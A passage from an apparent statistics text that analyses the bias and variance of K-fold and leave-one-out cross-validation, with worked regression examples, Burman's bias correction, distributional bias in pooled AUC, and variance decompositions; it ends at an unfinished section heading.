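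Suppose that $K$ divides $n$, so that each of the $K$ fits uses $m=n(K-1)/K$ observations. The observations in the part left out are independent of that fit and come from the same population. Their average loss therefore has expectation $\mathrm{Err}(m)$, the expected error at training size $m$. This holds for every part, so it also holds for the average over the parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CV}_K]=\mathrm{Err}(m),\qquad m=\frac{K-1}{K}\,n.$$

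The equality is exact, for any learner and any loss that scores observations one at a time. As an estimate of the expected error at size $m$, $K$-fold cross-validation has no bias at all. The bias appears when the analyst reads the figure as the error of a model fitted to all $n$ observations:

$$\mathrm{Bias}=\mathrm{Err}(m)-\mathrm{Err}(n).$$

The bias of cross-validation is the difference in the learning curve's height between $m$, the number of observations used to train each model, and $n$, the full sample size. If more data help the learner, the curve falls from $m$ to $n$ and the estimate is too high on average.

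In the regression example, with 20 normal inputs and a noise variance of 1, the learning curve is $\mathrm{Err}(m)=1+20/(m-21)$. The true error at $n=100$ is 1.253.

| Procedure | Observations behind each fit | Expected estimate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 99 | 1.256 | 0.003 |
| 10-fold | 90 | 1.290 | 0.037 |
| 5-fold | 80 | 1.339 | 0.086 |
| 2-fold | 50 | 1.690 | 0.437 |
| Single 50/50 hold-out | 50 | 1.690 | 0.437 |

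The 50/50 hold-out has the same bias as two-fold cross-validation because both fit the model to 50 observations. It overstates the error by almost as much as the apparent error understates it (0.453). The leave-one-out bootstrap, which also fits the model to fewer distinct observations than the full sample contains, overstates the error too.

Many learning curves have roughly the form $c+a/m$, where $c$ is the error with unlimited data and $a/m$ is the extra error from having only $m$ observations. Substituting this into the bias gives

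$$\mathrm{Bias}\approx\frac{a}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}.$$

Ten-fold cross-validation thus inflates the extra error by a ninth, five-fold inflates it by a quarter, and two-fold doubles it. In the example the inflation is larger (15%, 34% and 173%, respectively), because 20 coefficients are a lot for 100 observations, which makes the curve steeper than $a/m$.

The sign of the bias depends on the learner. Arlot and Celisse note that pessimism is certain only for a "smart" rule, one whose expected error falls as the sample grows, and that the one-nearest-neighbor classifier is not smart. Least squares can fail this condition too. If there are 100 observations and 95 inputs, all unrelated to the outcome, its expected error is 24.75. Five-fold cross-validation fits to 80 observations, fewer than the number of inputs. If the learner then uses the interpolator with the smallest norm, its expected error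 is $1+80/14=6.71$. The extra 20 observations in the full sample make the model much worse, so cross-validation understates the error by about 18.

### When the bias matters

For an analyst with one data set, the bias matters if it is large compared with the random variation of the estimate. Bates and colleagues distinguish cases by how the number of parameters grows with the sample size $n$. When the number of parameters is fixed, the bias is of order $1/n$ and the standard deviation of the estimate is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias becomes negligible as the sample grows. When the number of parameters grows in proportion to the sample, and all of them matter, the bias of $K$-fold cross-validation with a fixed $K$ approaches a positive constant.

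The regression formula quantifies both situations. The last column gives the standard deviation of generalized cross-validation, which is easy to calculate exactly and shows the scale of the random variation.

| Observations | Inputs | Bias of 10-fold | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.037 | 0.198 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.0023 | 0.046 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.014 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.036 | 0.063 |
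| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.036 | 0.020 |

With 20 inputs at every sample size, the bias is never more than a fifth of the standard deviation. With one input for every five observations, the bias is minor at $n=100$ but larger than the standard deviation at $n=10{,}000$. The bias depends more on the ratio of inputs to observations than on either number alone. With 80 inputs and 100 observations, the expected error is 5.21, while leave-one-out averages 5.44 and ten-fold cross-validation averages 9.89.

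The third situation is a sparse model, in which only a few of many inputs have any effect. A method such as the lasso can find those inputs if the sample is large enough, but may do much worse with a slightly smaller one. If it needed 95 observations, an analyst with 100 would have a good model, but ten-fold cross-validation would fit each of its models to only 90. In *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018) applied the lasso to simulated samples of 250 observations and 1,000 inputs, of which 50 had an effect. Averaged over 500 samples, the estimates from three, five and ten folds were too high. The bias shrank as the number of folds rose, and was smallest for leave-one-out.

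Even a learner that barely reacts to any single observation can have a bias that does not vanish. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2022), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, study learners for which deleting one of $n$ training observations changes the loss on any case by at most $C/n$. Going from $n$ observations to $n(K-1)/K$ means deleting $n/K$ of them, and the changes can add up to

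$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n}\frac{C}{i}\;\le\;C\log\frac{K}{K-1}.$$

For five folds this bound is $0.22\,C$ and for ten folds $0.11\,C$, whatever the sample size. They construct a regression problem in which the bias nearly reaches the bound. The loss in this problem falls by about $2/n$ with each added observation, so the learning curve falls logarithmically. The problem is artificial, since the loss has an upper limit and the curve cannot fall this way forever. Each larger sample needs a new problem with a higher limit. The example rules out a general guarantee for stable learners but does not imply that the usual ones have a bias this large.

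The bias also affects comparisons between models, because it is larger for the model that needs more data. Suppose that the outcome depends on 50 independent normal inputs and that 30 of them together contribute 0.8 to its variance. With 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, least squares on all 50 inputs has an expected error of 2.02. A model that omits those 30 has an expected error of 2.26, so the larger model is better. Five-fold cross-validation reverses the order, with average scores of 2.72 for the larger model and 2.41 for the smaller one. Ten-fold cross-validation narrowly favors the larger model (2.28 against 2.32), and leave-one-out favors it clearly (2.04 against 2.26).

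Arlot and Celisse report a general result of Shao's for linear regression: in large samples, leaving out a fixed share of the data effectively replaces the 2 in the $C_p$ penalty with $1+1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share used for fitting. This factor is 2.25 when four fifths of the data go to fitting and 3 when half do. They also cite experiments in which a heavier penalty often led to better choices when the signal was weak, and others in which leave-one-out estimated the error best but ten-fold cross-validation picked better models.

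The effect on tuning is easy to see in ridge regression. Liu and Dobriban (2019), in *Ridge Regression*, study a setting with many small effects and a number of inputs proportional to $n$. The best penalty is then $p\sigma^2/(n\alpha^2)$, where $\alpha^2$ is the total strength of the signal. It is inversely proportional to the sample size because a model fitted to more data needs less shrinkage. Cross-validation finds the best penalty for $n(K-1)/K$ observations, which is too large for $n$ observations by a factor of $K/(K-1)$. Multiplying the chosen penalty by $(K-1)/K$, or 0.8 for five folds, corrects this before the model is fitted to all the data.

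The gain in accuracy was small in their two real data sets. The adjustment lowered the test error by 0.00024 on a set of songs, where the lowest achievable error was 0.848, and by 0.0022 on a set of flights, where the lowest was 0.135. The error of ridge regression changes little near the best penalty, so a penalty that is 25% too large barely raises it. *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (2023) likewise reports that five-fold cross-validation tuned the penalty to nearly the best possible performance in its experiments. A noticeable bias in the error estimate can therefore do almost no harm to the choice of penalty.

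### Correcting the bias

Repeating the procedure with new random partitions does not reduce the upward bias. Every repetition fits to $m$ observations and so has expectation $\mathrm{Err}(m)$, as does the average of the repetitions. In the regression example, ten-fold cross-validation averages 1.290 over many data sets whether the analyst runs it once or twenty times on each. Averaging a thousand 50/50 hold-outs still gives 1.690 on average. Repetition reduces only the noise from the random splits.

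More folds do reduce the bias, at the price of more fits. In 1989 Burman proposed a correction that needs only one fit beyond the original $K$, and Arlot and Celisse give it in this form:

$$\mathrm{CV}_K^{\mathrm{corr}}=\mathrm{CV}_K+\overline{\mathrm{err}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL\big(y_i,\hat f^{(-k)}(x_i)\big).$$

The last term is the average error of the $K$ models, each scored on all $n$ observations. The difference between the last two terms estimates how much the error falls when the learner trains on the whole sample instead of $K-1$ of its $K$ parts.

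It is not obvious why this should work, since both terms involve scoring models on their own training data. When the parts are equal in size, a rearrangement makes it clearer:

$$\mathrm{CV}_K^{\mathrm{corr}}=\overline{\mathrm{err}}+\frac{K-1}{K}\Big(\mathrm{CV}_K-\overline{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{folds}}\Big),$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{err}}_{\mathrm{folds}}$ is the average apparent error of the $K$ models on their own training sets. The bracket is the optimism of a model fitted to $m$ observations. For many learners the optimism is inversely proportional to the sample size, so multiplying by $(K-1)/K$ converts it to the optimism at size $n$. Adding that to the apparent error of the full model gives its prediction error. If the proportionality is exact, the corrected estimate is exactly unbiased. Arlot (2017), in *Validation croisée*, proves exact unbiasedness at every sample size under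 an assumption about how the errors depend on $n$, and describes Burman's original large-sample argument as a proof that such an assumption holds approximately for sufficiently regular learners.

In the regression example, the ten fits have an average apparent error of $1-20/90=0.778$, so the corrected ten-fold estimate averages $0.80+0.9\times(1.290-0.778)=1.261$. The correction reduces the bias from 0.037 to 0.008 with ten folds, from 0.086 to 0.018 with five, and from 0.437 to 0.092 with two.

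For least squares with normal inputs, the correction leaves exactly $(p+1)/n$ of the bias, or 21% here, for any number of folds. With 80 inputs it leaves 81%, and the corrected ten-fold estimate averages 9.00 when the true error is 5.21. The correction therefore removes the smallest share of the bias when the bias is largest, because the optimism is then far from proportional to $1/n$.

For their stable learners, Aghbalou and colleagues prove that the corrected estimate converges to the true error of the fitted model as the sample grows, even with a fixed number of folds. They also used it to choose the penalty of a support vector machine on four regression and four classification data sets, with three, four and five folds. The penalty it chose gave a lower test error in every comparison. On a data set of concrete strengths, for example, the mean squared error was 126 instead of 147 with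 three folds, and 124 instead of 137 with five. Most of the differences were smaller than the estimated standard deviations of the test errors, so the consistency of the improvement is better evidence than the size of any one gain.

### Leave-one-out from a single fit

Leave-one-out has almost no bias of this kind, but it seems to require $n$ fits. For least squares it requires only one. Let $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$ be the prediction for case $i$ from the model fitted without it. Now put case $i$ back, but with its outcome changed to $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$. This new point lies exactly on the fitted surface, so adding it doesn't alter the least-squares fit, and the fitted value at $x_i$ is still $\hat y_i^{(-i)}$. Next, change the outcome back to the real $y_i$. The fitted value moves by the leverage $h_{ii}$ times the change in the outcome:

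$$\hat y_i-\hat y_i^{(-i)}=h_{ii}\big(y_i-\hat y_i^{(-i)}\big).$$

Rearranging gives the held-out residual in terms of the ordinary one, and hence the whole estimate:

$$y_i-\hat y_i^{(-i)}=\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_{ii}},\qquad \mathrm{CV}_n=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{y_i-\hat y_i}{1-h_{ii}}\Big)^2.$$

In the toy problem with the numbers 2, 4, 6 and 8, every leverage is ¼ and the residuals are −3, −1, 1 and 3. Dividing them by 0.75 gives −4, −1.33, 1.33 and 4, whose squares average 8.89, the same as the result from the four separate fits earlier. For a case with a leverage of 0.9, the residual is multiplied by ten, because the fit follows that outcome so closely that the ordinary residual is almost uninformative.

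Rahnama Rad and Maleki extend this to other losses and to penalized models. They start from the full fit and take a single step of Newton's method, a standard way of minimizing a smooth function, toward the fit without case $i$. This gives a formula in which a generalized leverage replaces $h_{ii}$. For squared error without a penalty, it reduces to the formula above. For the lasso, the leverage involves only the variables the lasso kept. The calculation adds a matrix inversion and two matrix multiplications to the original fit, and the approximation error vanishes as the data grow, even when there are more inputs than observations.

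Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020), in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error*, prove that for a family of smooth penalized regressions, including logistic regression with a ridge penalty, the expected squared difference between the leave-one-out estimate and the conditional error is at most a constant divided by $n$. The bound holds even when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the sample size, a setting where five-fold cross-validation's bias does not vanish as the sample grows.

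### An average that no sample attains

Bias is an average over all the samples that might have been drawn, so an estimate can have a small bias and still be useless in every one of them. For example, a rule might ignore the inputs and predict whichever class is more common in its training set. If cases and controls are equally common in the population, the rule is wrong half the time whichever class it predicts. Suppose the study has 10 cases and 10 controls.

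Leaving out a case gives a training set of 9 cases and 10 controls, so the rule predicts "control" and is wrong. Leaving out a control makes the rule predict "case", which is also wrong. The leave-one-out error is therefore 100%, although the true error is 50%.

The learning-curve equality still holds, because it averages over random samples of 20 people from the population. Samples with exactly 10 cases occur 17.6% of the time and give an estimate of 100%. In any other sample, removing one person cannot change which class is in the majority, so the rule misclassifies exactly the people in the minority class. The estimate is 45% with 11 cases and 9 controls, 40% with 12 and 8, and so on. The estimates from these unbalanced samples average 39.3%. The overall average is $0.176\times100\%+0.824\times39.3\%=50\%$, as the equality requires, although no sample gives an estimate strictly between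 45% and 100%.

Stratified folds, which each have the same mix of classes as the whole sample, remove the problem in the balanced sample. With ten folds of one case and one control, every training set has nine of each. However the rule breaks the tie, it classifies one of the two held-out people correctly, so the estimated error is 50%.

### Pooled predictions and ranking metrics

Leaving out an observation shifts the class balance of the training set away from that observation's class, and this can distort the evaluation even of learners far better than the majority rule. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) call this effect distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. In a sample of $N$ people, each either a case or a control, the proportion of cases in the training set is $1/(N-1)$ lower when a case is left out than when a control is. With 10 cases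 and 10 controls, the proportion is 9/19, or 0.474, when a case is left out and 10/19, or 0.526, when a control is left out.

The shift most distorts metrics that depend on how a model ranks people. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting one half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A single held-out person can't be ranked against anyone, so analysts who use leave-one-out usually pool the $N$ predictions and compute one AUC, which compares scores from different fitted models. The learning-curve equality doesn't cover this pooled AUC, because the equality applies to averages of losses that each involve one observation and one fit.

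Suppose a model has learned nothing and predicts the proportion of cases in its training set. Every case gets a score of 0.474 and every control 0.526, so the pooled AUC is 0, the worst possible. A model that predicts the negative of that proportion gets a perfect AUC of 1. Real learners are more like the first model, since they tend to predict the average outcome when the inputs are uninformative.

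Austin and colleagues tested this on data with random inputs and labels, where any fair evaluation should give an AUC of 0.5 on average. Logistic regression with a ridge penalty had a mean leave-one-out AUC of 0.23. Random forests and a five-nearest-neighbor rule both scored 0.48, because their predictions stayed less close to the training average. The AUC for logistic regression ranged from 0 with the strongest penalties to 0.48 with the weakest. An analyst who tunes the penalty by pooled leave-one-out AUC will therefore tend to choose too little shrinkage, the opposite of the ridge bias that Liu and Dobriban describe.

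On real data the effect was smaller but usually in the same direction. Across 49 public data sets, each cut to 50 observations, the median AUC of penalized logistic regression was 0.74 with ordinary leave-one-out and 0.81 after correction. In four reanalyses of published medical models, the correction raised the AUC by between 0.005 and 0.021. The true AUC in these data sets is unknown, so the evidence that the correction makes the estimate more accurate comes from the random data, where it restored the average AUC to 0.5.

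Their correction, rebalanced leave-one-out, drops one extra person from each training set, chosen at random from the class opposite to that of the person left out. The proportion of cases is then the same in every training set, but the model is fitted to $N-2$ people instead of $N-1$. For a numerical outcome no exact match may exist, so the procedure drops the observation that brings the training average closest to the overall average without passing it. This works less well. With random data, the median $R^2$ rose only from −0.016 to −0.009, when it should have been 0.

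Stratified folds also work, but only if each fold can match the sample's class proportions exactly. In simulations with five people left out at a time, the AUC on random data averaged 0.50 when 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the sample were cases. With 10% or 30% it was below 0.45, because those percentages of five aren't whole numbers. Austin and colleagues advise against subtracting each model's average training prediction from its scores afterward. In some of their tests, such as those of nearest-neighbor rules with few neighbors, this made the performance look better than it was.

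Another remedy is to compare only scores that come from the same fit. For each possible case–control pair, leave-pair-out cross-validation removes the pair, fits to the rest, and checks whether the case gets the higher score. With 10 cases and 10 controls, that takes 100 fits, each to 9 cases and 9 controls, so the class balance never shifts. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, treat the AUC as an average over case–control pairs whose members were held out together. If every fit has the same number of cases and the same number of controls, the estimate is unbiased for the expected AUC at that training size, and the learning-curve argument applies again. O'Connell and Speiser also describe paired $K$-fold cross-validation, which evaluates every pair and approaches leave-pair-out as the number of folds grows.

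## Does using more folds make cross-validation more variable?

Leave-one-out has almost no bias, and for least squares it takes no more computation than a single fit. Courses and textbooks still usually advise against it, because they teach that its low bias comes with a high variance. With 100 observations, any two of its training sets share 98 of their 99 members. Two training sets of ten-fold cross-validation share 80 of 90, and those of two-fold cross-validation share none. The usual argument is that nearly identical training sets produce nearly identical rules, whose errors are highly correlated, and an average of highly correlated numbers varies a lot. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives this explanation, for example.

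For most well-behaved learners, recent theory contradicts the usual advice that more folds make cross-validation more variable. The number of folds has little effect on the variance for these learners, and leave-one-out has the smallest variance. But the usual advice is right for some unstable learners.

### The evidence for the usual advice

Breiman and Spector (1992), cited by Efron and Tibshirani, found that leave-one-out has a higher variance than five-fold or ten-fold cross-validation when the prediction rule is unstable, meaning that small changes in the training data can change its predictions a lot. In *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection*, Kohavi (1995) ran a decision-tree program and a simple probabilistic classifier more than half a million times on real data sets. He recommended ten-fold cross-validation with stratified folds,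 even when there is enough computing power to use more folds. Efron and Tibshirani concluded from their own simulations that leave-one-out "can suffer from high variability in some problems" and that five or ten folds give a lower variance.

These findings are all narrower than the usual teaching that more folds make cross-validation more variable. Breiman and Spector's finding concerns unstable rules. Kohavi's recommendation is about choosing between models, and the previous section showed that the best number of folds for that can differ from the best number for estimating a model's error. Efron and Tibshirani limit their conclusion to "some problems".

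Their simulations with the one-nearest-neighbor classifier are a good place to look for the effect because the rule is very unstable. Each of four experiments used 200 simulated training sets of 14 or 20 cases in two classes. In two of the experiments, the inputs carried no information about the class. The table gives the standard deviation of each estimate across the training sets.

| Experiment | Cases | Inputs | Leave-one-out | Five-fold, one partition | Five-fold, average of ten partitions |
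|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14 | 5, informative | 0.161 | 0.167 | 0.144 |
| 6 | 14 | 5, uninformative | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 7 | 20 | 2, informative | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.122 |
| 8 | 20 | 2, uninformative | 0.136 | 0.139 | 0.117 |

Leave-one-out varied less than a single run of five-fold cross-validation in three of the four experiments. Their standard deviations differ by 2% to 8%, and a standard deviation from 200 samples has a random error of about 5%, so the two methods were about equally variable. The last column shows a clearer difference. Five-fold cross-validation averaged over ten partitions had a standard deviation 8% to 18% below that of leave-one-out, although it took 50 fits instead of 14 or 20.

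Part of the confusion may come from the word "variance". *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* notes that the usual claim that more folds increase variance is certainly true of the variance between folds. In leave-one-out, each fold holds one case, so with 0–1 loss its error rate is either 0% or 100%, whereas a fold of ten cases usually has an error rate in between. But an analyst reports the average over all folds, and the spread between folds does not show how much that average would change with a new sample.

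### The variance in terms of three quantities

Whatever the number of folds, the estimate is an average of $n$ held-out losses. The variance of an average is the sum of the covariances between all pairs of its terms, counting each term paired with itself, divided by $n^2$. When the folds are equal in size, only three values can occur in this sum. Let $v$ be the variance of one held-out loss, $c_{\mathrm w}$ the covariance of two losses within the same fold, and $c_{\mathrm b}$ the covariance of two losses in different folds. Each loss shares its fold with $n/K-1$ others and has $n-n/K$ in other folds, so

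$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CV}_K)=\frac{v}{n}+\frac{n/K-1}{n}\,c_{\mathrm w}+\frac{n-n/K}{n}\,c_{\mathrm b}.$$

Bengio and Grandvalet wrote the variance in this form in 2004 while proving that a single run of cross-validation can't give an unbiased estimate of it.

The usual argument that more folds make cross-validation more variable rests on $c_{\mathrm b}$, the covariance between losses in different folds. On this view, $c_{\mathrm b}$ grows as the training sets overlap more, and leave-one-out gives it almost all the weight. The argument leaves out two things. Losses within a fold are also correlated, because the same fitted rule produces all of them, and there are more such pairs when there are fewer folds. Losses in different folds are also related for a reason separate from overlap, since each observation helps to train the rule that scores the other.

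### An exact example

The rule that predicts every outcome by the training average is simple enough to show these effects exactly. Suppose that the outcomes are normal with variance 1, there are no inputs, and the loss is squared error. For a held-out case, the prediction error $y_i-\bar y_T$ has variance $1+1/m$, where $m=n(K-1)/K$ is the training size. The square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance $a$ has variance $2a^2$, and the squares of two such variables with covariance $c$ have covariance $2c^2$. This gives

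$$v=2\Big(1+\frac1m\Big)^2,\qquad c_{\mathrm w}=\frac{2}{m^2},\qquad c_{\mathrm b}=2\Big(\frac{n-2n/K}{m^2}-\frac2m\Big)^2.$$

The first term inside the bracket in $c_{\mathrm b}$ comes from the training cases that two folds share, and the second comes from each case helping to train the rule used to predict the other. For $n=100$ the values are as follows.

| Folds | Variance of one loss | Covariance within a fold | Covariance between folds | Variance of the estimate |
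|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.081 | 0.00080 | 0.00320 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 2.050 | 0.00031 | 0.00049 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 2.045 | 0.00025 | 0.00030 | 0.0207 |
| 100 | 2.041 | none | 0.00021 | 0.0206 |

The covariance between folds is largest for two-fold cross-validation, whose two training sets have no observation in common. If the first half of the data happens to have a high average and the second a low one, each half's average predicts the other half poorly, so the losses in both folds are high. Leave-one-out, whose training sets overlap the most, has the smallest covariance between folds and the smallest variance.

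A formula for any number of folds follows from splitting the total sum of squares around the sample mean into a part within folds, $W$, and a part between folds, $B$. The difference between a fold's average and the average of the other folds is $K/(K-1)$ times its distance from the overall average, so

$$\mathrm{CV}_K=\frac1n\Big[W+\Big(\frac{K}{K-1}\Big)^2B\Big].$$

For normal data $W$ and $B$ are independent chi-squared variables with $n-K$ and $K-1$ degrees of freedom, each with a variance of twice its degrees of freedom. Hence

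$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CV}_K)=\frac{2}{n^2}\Big[n-K+\frac{K^4}{(K-1)^3}\Big].$$

In two-fold cross-validation, $B$ has one degree of freedom and a multiplier of four, so a chance difference between the two halves has a large effect on the estimate. Leave-one-out multiplies the whole sum of squares by only 1.02.

The apparent error, $(W+B)/n$, has the lowest variance, 0.0198, but its mean is 0.99, while the true expected error is 1.01. Leave-one-out has a mean of 1.0101 and two-fold cross-validation a mean of 1.02. The standard deviations of these estimates all lie between 0.141 and 0.151, so in this problem the choice of $K$ matters much less than random variation between samples.

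### Why the leading term does not depend on the number of folds

The example covers one learner, but O'Connell and Speiser prove a general identity for the variance that is exact at every sample size. The identity is based on the two ways each observation affects the estimate. An observation contributes its own loss when its fold is scored, and in the other $K-1$ rounds it helps fit the rules that score other observations.

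Two quantities measure an observation's influence in these roles. The validation influence $A_i$ is the expected loss of observation $i$ when it is outside the training set, averaged over all possible training sets, minus the population mean of that loss. The training influence $B_i$ is how much including observation $i$ in the training set changes the fitted rule's expected error, multiplied by $m$ so that it does not shrink as the sample grows. An observation far from the others might have a large influence in both roles, because it is hard to predict and distorts the rule.

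In $K$-fold cross-validation, every observation supplies one of the $n$ losses, so its weight in the validation role is $1/n$. It also belongs to $K-1$ training sets. Each of these produces a share $1/K$ of the estimate, and the observation is one of its $n(K-1)/K$ members. Its weight in the training role is therefore

$$(K-1)\cdot\frac1K\cdot\frac{K}{n(K-1)}=\frac1n.$$

The number of folds cancels. Using more folds puts each observation into more training sets, but each of those sets then counts for less of the estimate. The estimate becomes

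$$\mathrm{CV}_K=\mathrm{Err}(m)+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(A_i+B_i)+\text{joint effects},$$

where the joint effects are those parts of the estimate that depend on two or more observations together. They are uncorrelated with the sum, so the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CV}_K)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{n}+\text{the variance of the joint effects}.$$

If each training observation has only a small effect on the fitted rule, the joint effects usually account for a shrinking share of the variance as the sample grows, so the first term dominates. The number of folds affects the first term only through the training size $m$, and that dependence also fades as long as the influences stabilize with more data.

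The overlap argument fails because using more folds raises the covariance between folds but reduces the contribution from covariance within folds. For simplicity, suppose that the two influences are uncorrelated and that the training influence has variance $T$. To leading order, two-fold cross-validation has a within-fold covariance of $2T/n$ and a between-fold covariance of 0. For ten folds, they are $1.11T/n$ and $0.99T/n$. With ten folds, fewer pairs of observations are in the same fold, and the fitted rule that each pair shares varies less. Weighted by the numbers of pairs, the covariances add $T/n$ to the variance of the estimate in both cases.

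For many learners, the training influence vanishes in large samples. When a rule is fitted by minimizing the loss used to score it, its expected error is near the minimum, so a small change caused by one training observation leaves that error almost unchanged. Examples are logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood and scored by the log-likelihood, and the training average with squared error. In the example above, the combined influence of an observation is $(1+1/m)$ times its squared distance from the population mean, centered at zero. This gives a leading variance term of 0.0208 for two folds and 0.0204 for leave-one-out. Joint effects of pairs of observations add the remaining 0.0020 and 0.0002.

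### When leave-one-out has the smallest variance

To compare numbers of folds more finely, O'Connell and Speiser split the variance into sampling variance and split noise. For an average of $R$ independent runs of $K$-fold cross-validation,

$$\mathrm{Var}=\mathrm{Var}_{\mathrm{samp}}(m)+\frac{\mathrm{Noise}_K}{R},$$

where $\mathrm{Noise}_K$ is the split noise of a single partition. The sampling variance depends on the learner, the population, the sample size and the training size, but not on how the analyst chose the splits. It is therefore a lower bound for every procedure that trains on $m$ observations.

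Leave-one-out has only one possible partition, so it has no split noise, and its variance is the sampling variance at training size $n-1$. If the sampling variance does not rise with the training size, no $K$-fold procedure, repeated or not, has a smaller variance. O'Connell and Speiser expect this condition to hold for well-behaved learners, since a rule fitted to more data is normally more stable, but it is false for some learners.

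Under a second condition, on the joint effects of pairs, they also show that the best use of a fixed number of fits is a single run with as many folds as possible, up to terms that are negligible in large samples. In the example with the training average, using twenty fits for ten runs of two-fold cross-validation gives a variance of 0.0212, while using them for one run of twenty-fold gives 0.0207. The single run also has less bias.

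O'Connell and Speiser checked the identity by simulation. They drew two inputs uniformly from a square and generated either a numerical outcome, scored by squared error, or a yes-or-no outcome, with predicted probabilities scored by the AUC and the Brier score (the squared error of a probability). The learner was a kernel smoother, which predicts with an average of the training outcomes that gives nearby cases more weight. Sample sizes were 250, 500 and 1,000. They ran two-, five- and ten-fold cross-validation, leave-one-out (except for the AUC), and ten random splits with either half or nine tenths of the data used for fitting. They measured each variance over 100,000 simulated data sets and calculated the theoretical constants separately, without fitting them to the results.

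At 250 observations, the variance for squared error and the Brier score fell steadily from two folds to five, ten and leave-one-out. Across 51 combinations, the measured total variance was between 0.992 and 1.060 times the predicted value. For split noise, the ratio was between 0.899 and 1.051. Without the pair effects, the predictions were off by up to 23% for the total variance and 73% for the split noise.

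The differences in variance are small with more than a few folds. For the Brier score with 250 observations, the formula's constants imply that the variance is about 18% higher for two-fold cross-validation than for leave-one-out, but only about 1% higher for ten-fold. The simulation is good evidence that the formula is right, but it used only one smooth learner, so it is weak evidence about how often the formula's conditions hold in practice.

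### Earlier theory

Several earlier results point the same way for narrower classes of problem. In 1989 Burman derived an expansion of the variance of repeated $K$-fold cross-validation with his bias correction, in which the number of repetitions appears only in a term of order $1/n^2$. For the learners he considered, the random choice of split therefore contributes little to the variance in large samples. In 2016 Arlot and Lerasle compared $K$-fold cross-validation with random splits at the same training size, for a density estimation method. $K$-fold had the smaller variance, which they attributed to its balanced use of the observations.

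*Optimality of Training/Test Size and Resampling Effectiveness of Cross-Validation Estimators* (2015) approximates the variance of $K$-fold cross-validation and proves that, under a sign condition on two constants in the approximation, leave-one-out minimizes it. Ten folds come close to the minimum. It gives the variance relative to leave-one-out as

$$\frac{2/n+4K/[(K-1)n^2]}{2/n+4/[(n-1)n]}.$$

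At $n=100$ the formula gives 1.019 for two folds and 1.002 for ten. The exact ratios in the example with the training average are 1.106 and 1.006. The formula's numerator matches the leading term for that example but omits the joint effects of pairs, which is why the formula makes two folds look better than they are.

In 2020 Austern and Zhou proved that the $K$-fold estimate is approximately normal in large samples, with a limiting variance that does not depend on $K$. Their proof assumes a form of stability in which replacing one training observation changes the loss on a new case very little, and replacing two changes it by almost exactly the sum of the separate changes. Lei's 2025 theory also assumes stability. It centers the estimate at the average error of the $K$ models fitted in the run, and it includes a condition under which this average coincides with the expected error at size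 $m$. In O'Connell and Speiser's terms, the two coincide when the training influence has no variance.

### Where more folds can mean more variance

The stability assumptions fail for the one-nearest-neighbor rule. Its prediction depends on a single training case, so pairs of observations have large joint effects. For one-nearest-neighbor regression with noise variance $\sigma^2$, O'Connell and Speiser prove that the joint effects contribute at least $4\sigma^4/n$ to the variance of cross-validation, however large the sample. This bound is of the same order as the whole variance, so the number of folds may matter.

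We can separate the two kinds of variance for this rule using Efron and Tibshirani's figures. In experiment 7, five-fold cross-validation had a variance of $0.144^2=0.0207$ with one partition and $0.122^2=0.0149$ with ten. Solving the formula for repeated cross-validation with $R=1$ and $R=10$ gives a split noise of about 0.0065 and a sampling variance of about 0.0142. Leave-one-out had a variance of $0.133^2=0.0177$, above the sampling variance of five-fold cross-validation. The same calculation also puts leave-one-out above five-fold in the other three experiments. So the condition that the sampling variance does not rise with the training size appears to fail here, and the old advice against leave-one-out holds if the analyst repeats five-fold cross-validation.

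This is because leave-one-out always predicts a case from its single nearest neighbor, so the loss is 0 or 1. In five-fold cross-validation with 20 cases, the training set contains 16 of the other 19, so it includes the nearest neighbor 84% of the time. Otherwise the prediction comes from a more distant neighbor. Over many partitions, each case's loss is averaged over several neighbors, so it depends less on any one of them. With a single partition, the noise from the random split cancels this gain.

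Ranking metrics are another exception, even for stable learners. Ordinary $K$-fold cross-validation compares a case with a control only if both are in the same fold. In a study with 50 cases and 50 controls, five-fold cross-validation compares 500 of the 2,500 pairs and ten-fold compares only 250, and the random partition determines which ones. More folds reduce the bias but increase this source of split noise, especially when one class is rare. In the simulation with the kernel smoother, the AUC had a smaller variance with five folds than with ten at every sample size. Paired $K$-fold cross-validation removes this noise, but it needs $K^2$ fits, or 100 for ten folds.

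The number of folds can also affect the leading term through a tuning parameter tied to the full sample size. If an analyst sets the ridge penalty to a fixed multiple of $n$ and keeps that value inside cross-validation, two-fold cross-validation fits each model to half the data with twice the penalty per observation used in the full fit. Its models therefore differ systematically from those of ten-fold cross-validation, however large the sample, and the variances of the two estimates can differ too. Choosing the penalty separately within each training set avoids this.

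Even a smooth and simple rule can violate the condition for leave-one-out. O'Connell and Speiser construct a rule for a yes-or-no outcome that predicts a probability halfway between the training average and 0.75. If the true probability is between 5/12 and 1/2, the sampling variance of the rule's Brier score rises with the training size. The effect is small and the example is artificial, but it shows why the result needs a condition on the learner.

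### What repeating the splits can and cannot reduce

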